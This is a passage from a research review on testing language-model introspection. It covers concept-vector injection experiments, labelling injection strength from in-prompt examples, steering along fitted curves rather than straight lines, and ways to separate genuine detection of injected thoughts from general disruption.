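Chance is 10% for location and 50% for the strength comparison. A uniform push toward any answer can't explain the substantial gains in location. The smallest model improved most, possibly because training used layers 0 to 15, while the tests covered the full depth of each model. Those layers are all of the smallest model's but only half of the 8B model's.

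Hahami and colleagues report that the ability generalized to comparing injection strengths, because accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2% in a version of the 1B model that also learned to name the concept. But 52.2% is about chance. The untrained model picked the weaker injection more often than the stronger one, so training removed a systematic error without producing a clear ability to compare strengths.

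They also trained the models on random vectors instead of concept vectors. The 1B model's location accuracy reached only 14.9%, and the larger models didn't improve. As in Rivera and Africa's experiment, the models seem to have learned to recognize certain directions rather than disturbances in general. Random vectors of the same length may also have disturbed the models too little for them to learn.

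### Reporting strength from examples in the prompt

Another group of researchers avoided fine-tuning. They gave models a conversation in which every user message used the same phrase, such as "On the low-medium-high scale, this is", and injected a concept vector during each of these messages. Each scripted reply correctly labeled the injection's strength as low, medium or high. After these examples, the model had to label a new injection itself.

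To control steering strength, the researchers first scaled each vector to the length of the activation it changed. They then found the highest strength at which each model could still reliably answer simple arithmetic questions. They set "low", "medium" and "high" relative to the strength that worked best in each model. That best strength ranged from a quarter of the maximum to the maximum itself.

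Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B became nearly perfect with enough examples. They also generalized to strengths that were not in the examples, calling weaker injections "low" and stronger ones "high". Qwen3-8B and two OLMo models did less well and didn't generalize this way.

The text is the same at every strength, so the models can't infer the label from the input, as they could in the task about ethical violations. A general push toward one label also can't make a model choose correctly among three. But if disruption grows with strength, the model could use it as a cue. It could learn from the examples which label goes with which level of disruption, without knowing that the disruption is a thought about cats. Passing an arithmetic test doesn't rule out milder disruption. If the model gave the same labels to equally disruptive random vectors, it would probably be reporting the size of the disruption.

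Two further tasks in the same experiment make disruption a less likely explanation. In one, the model had to add two numbers, then double the sum if it detected a particular emotion, such as anger. If the researchers injected some other concept, it had to give the ordinary sum. Making the word "anger" more likely would not help the model double a number, and general disruption would not help it double the sum for anger but not for other concepts. Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B did best. Gemma was nearly perfect with anger but much worse with fear and disgust. In the other task, the model had to summarize a numbered amendment to the US Constitution, or the next one if it detected the emotion. Only Gemma improved clearly on the baseline.

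These models therefore used the content of some injections to decide what to do, but they could have treated anger as a property of the user's message. An angry message without an injection would be a useful comparison.

### Steering along a curve

Weak injections reduce the distance from natural activations, but they still move in a straight line. Since natural activations may lie near a curved surface, another approach is to follow the curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* describes one way to do this, mostly with Llama 3.1 8B:

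1. Ask the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and record its activations at layer 28.
2. Reduce the activations to 64 dimensions and average those for questions with the same answer. This gives one point for each day.
3. Fit a smooth curve through the points. For weekdays it is a closed loop, with the days in order.
4. To steer from Tuesday to Friday, replace the model's activation with successive points along the curve.

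The two kinds of path have simple formulas:

straight: h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + th₁

curved: h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

Here h₀ and h₁ are the starting and ending activations, and t runs from 0 to 1. u₀ and u₁ are their positions along the curve, and s converts a position back into an activation. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Tuesday to Friday would be only about 0.22 from the center, far from any day, while the midpoint along the circle would still be at distance 1, between Wednesday and Thursday.

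The outputs followed the same pattern. The model's most likely answer moved smoothly through neighboring days along the curve, but along the straight line, probability jumped between non-neighboring days. Unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day on the straight line.

To measure how natural the outputs were, the researchers fitted a second curve to the model's answer probabilities without steering. They then computed how far the steered probabilities p were from the nearest point q on that curve, using the Bhattacharyya distance:

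d(p, q) = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

The distance is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. For weekdays, its average along the path was 0.34 with curved steering and 0.93 with straight steering. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, it was about 2.8 times smaller with curved steering. The second curve came from outputs, not activations, so the measurement doesn't guarantee the improvement. For a different task, *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) similarly reports that straight steering pushed next-token predictions away from the intended distribution and that steering along a fitted curve kept them closer to it.

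Unlike weekdays, a concept such as bread has no obvious place in a sequence. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need one. It fits a curved surface to activations from two contrasting sets of examples, such as neutral and enthusiastic answers, and steers within that surface. It then adds back the part of the original activation that the surface didn't capture. On artificial data with strong curvature, the steered points strayed about a third as far from the surface as they did with straight steering. The method was also generally more effective than straight steering at changing the behavior of two small language models.

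### An introspection test with natural activations

No published introspection test appears to have used either method. A test could start with a question whose answer is Tuesday and replace the activation at one token with a point on the way to Friday, either on the curve or on the straight line. The experimenter would choose the two points so that they changed the model's predictions on neutral text equally, and would stop intervening before asking anything about the model's state. The experimenter would then ask whether anything had altered the model's activations and which day it had been thinking about, along with an unrelated factual question that the model normally answers with an equally firm "no".

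If the model detects activations unlike any it produces naturally, it should report an injected thought more often on the straight path than on the curved one. If it detects thoughts that don't fit the context, as Lindsey suggests, it should report them on both paths, because Friday is out of place even when the activation is a normal one for Friday. A shift in answers to the factual question would suggest a general side effect. As a control, the experimenter could replace the activation with the average one for Tuesday, which changes the activation but not the day it represents.

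The straight and curved paths differ only between their shared endpoints. At the Friday endpoint, the test amounts to inserting a natural activation from another question, which researchers can do for many concepts without fitting a curve.

A more natural intervention also makes the detection question harder to score. If the inserted state closely resembles one the model could have reached by itself, "nothing unusual" may be a reasonable answer. Asking the model which day it was thinking of avoids this problem. It also allows the paired test from Tang and colleagues, since the experimenter can ask the same question about both natural and inserted states.

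### When a weak injection produces no report

Lowering the strength of an injection reduces its side effects, but it also weakens the injected thought. If a model reports an injection that barely changes its output, disruption is an unlikely explanation. But if it reports nothing, either it can't introspect or the injection was too weak to create a state worth reporting.

Ferrara proposes measuring detection at several strengths and estimating what would remain as the effect on the model's output approached zero:

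m₀ = lim (D → 0) [P(yes | injection, D) − P(yes | no injection)]

D measures how much the injection changes the next-token probabilities. The share of detection due to disruption is 1 − m₀/m, where m is the average increase in the rate of "yes" over all injection strengths and m₀ is the estimated increase at D = 0. If m is 20 percentage points and m₀ is 5, disruption would account for 75% of the effect.

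The calculation assumes that a model could introspect on a state that has almost no effect on its output. A genuine ability might fade as the injection gets weaker, so counting everything that disappears as disruption could underestimate that ability. An m₀ clearly above zero is good evidence of access to the state, but an m₀ of zero doesn't show whether the model lacks access or loses it as the injection weakens.

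Ferrara ran two checks that make a null result easier to interpret. A linear probe trained to detect interventions from the activations was right 95.8% of the time in one model and 75.0% in another, against a chance rate of 50%, so the information was available. A version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to report interventions classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered trials correctly, so the test could register a correct report.

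Training results can also show which strengths are worth testing. Rivera and Africa's Gemma 2 9B never reported injections at strength 0.5, even after training, so an untrained version's failure to report them at that strength would mean little. Thompson and colleagues' Gemma 3 27B detected every injection at strength 1, so if an untrained version misses them under the same conditions, it isn't because the signal is absent.

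Even then, a probe or a trained detector may respond to a trace that plays no part in the model's thinking. If the injected concept is bread, for example, a researcher would also need to show that the weak injection still affects the model's behavior, such as which of two equally suitable foods it mentions. Otherwise, the injection may have detectably changed the activations without making the model think about bread.
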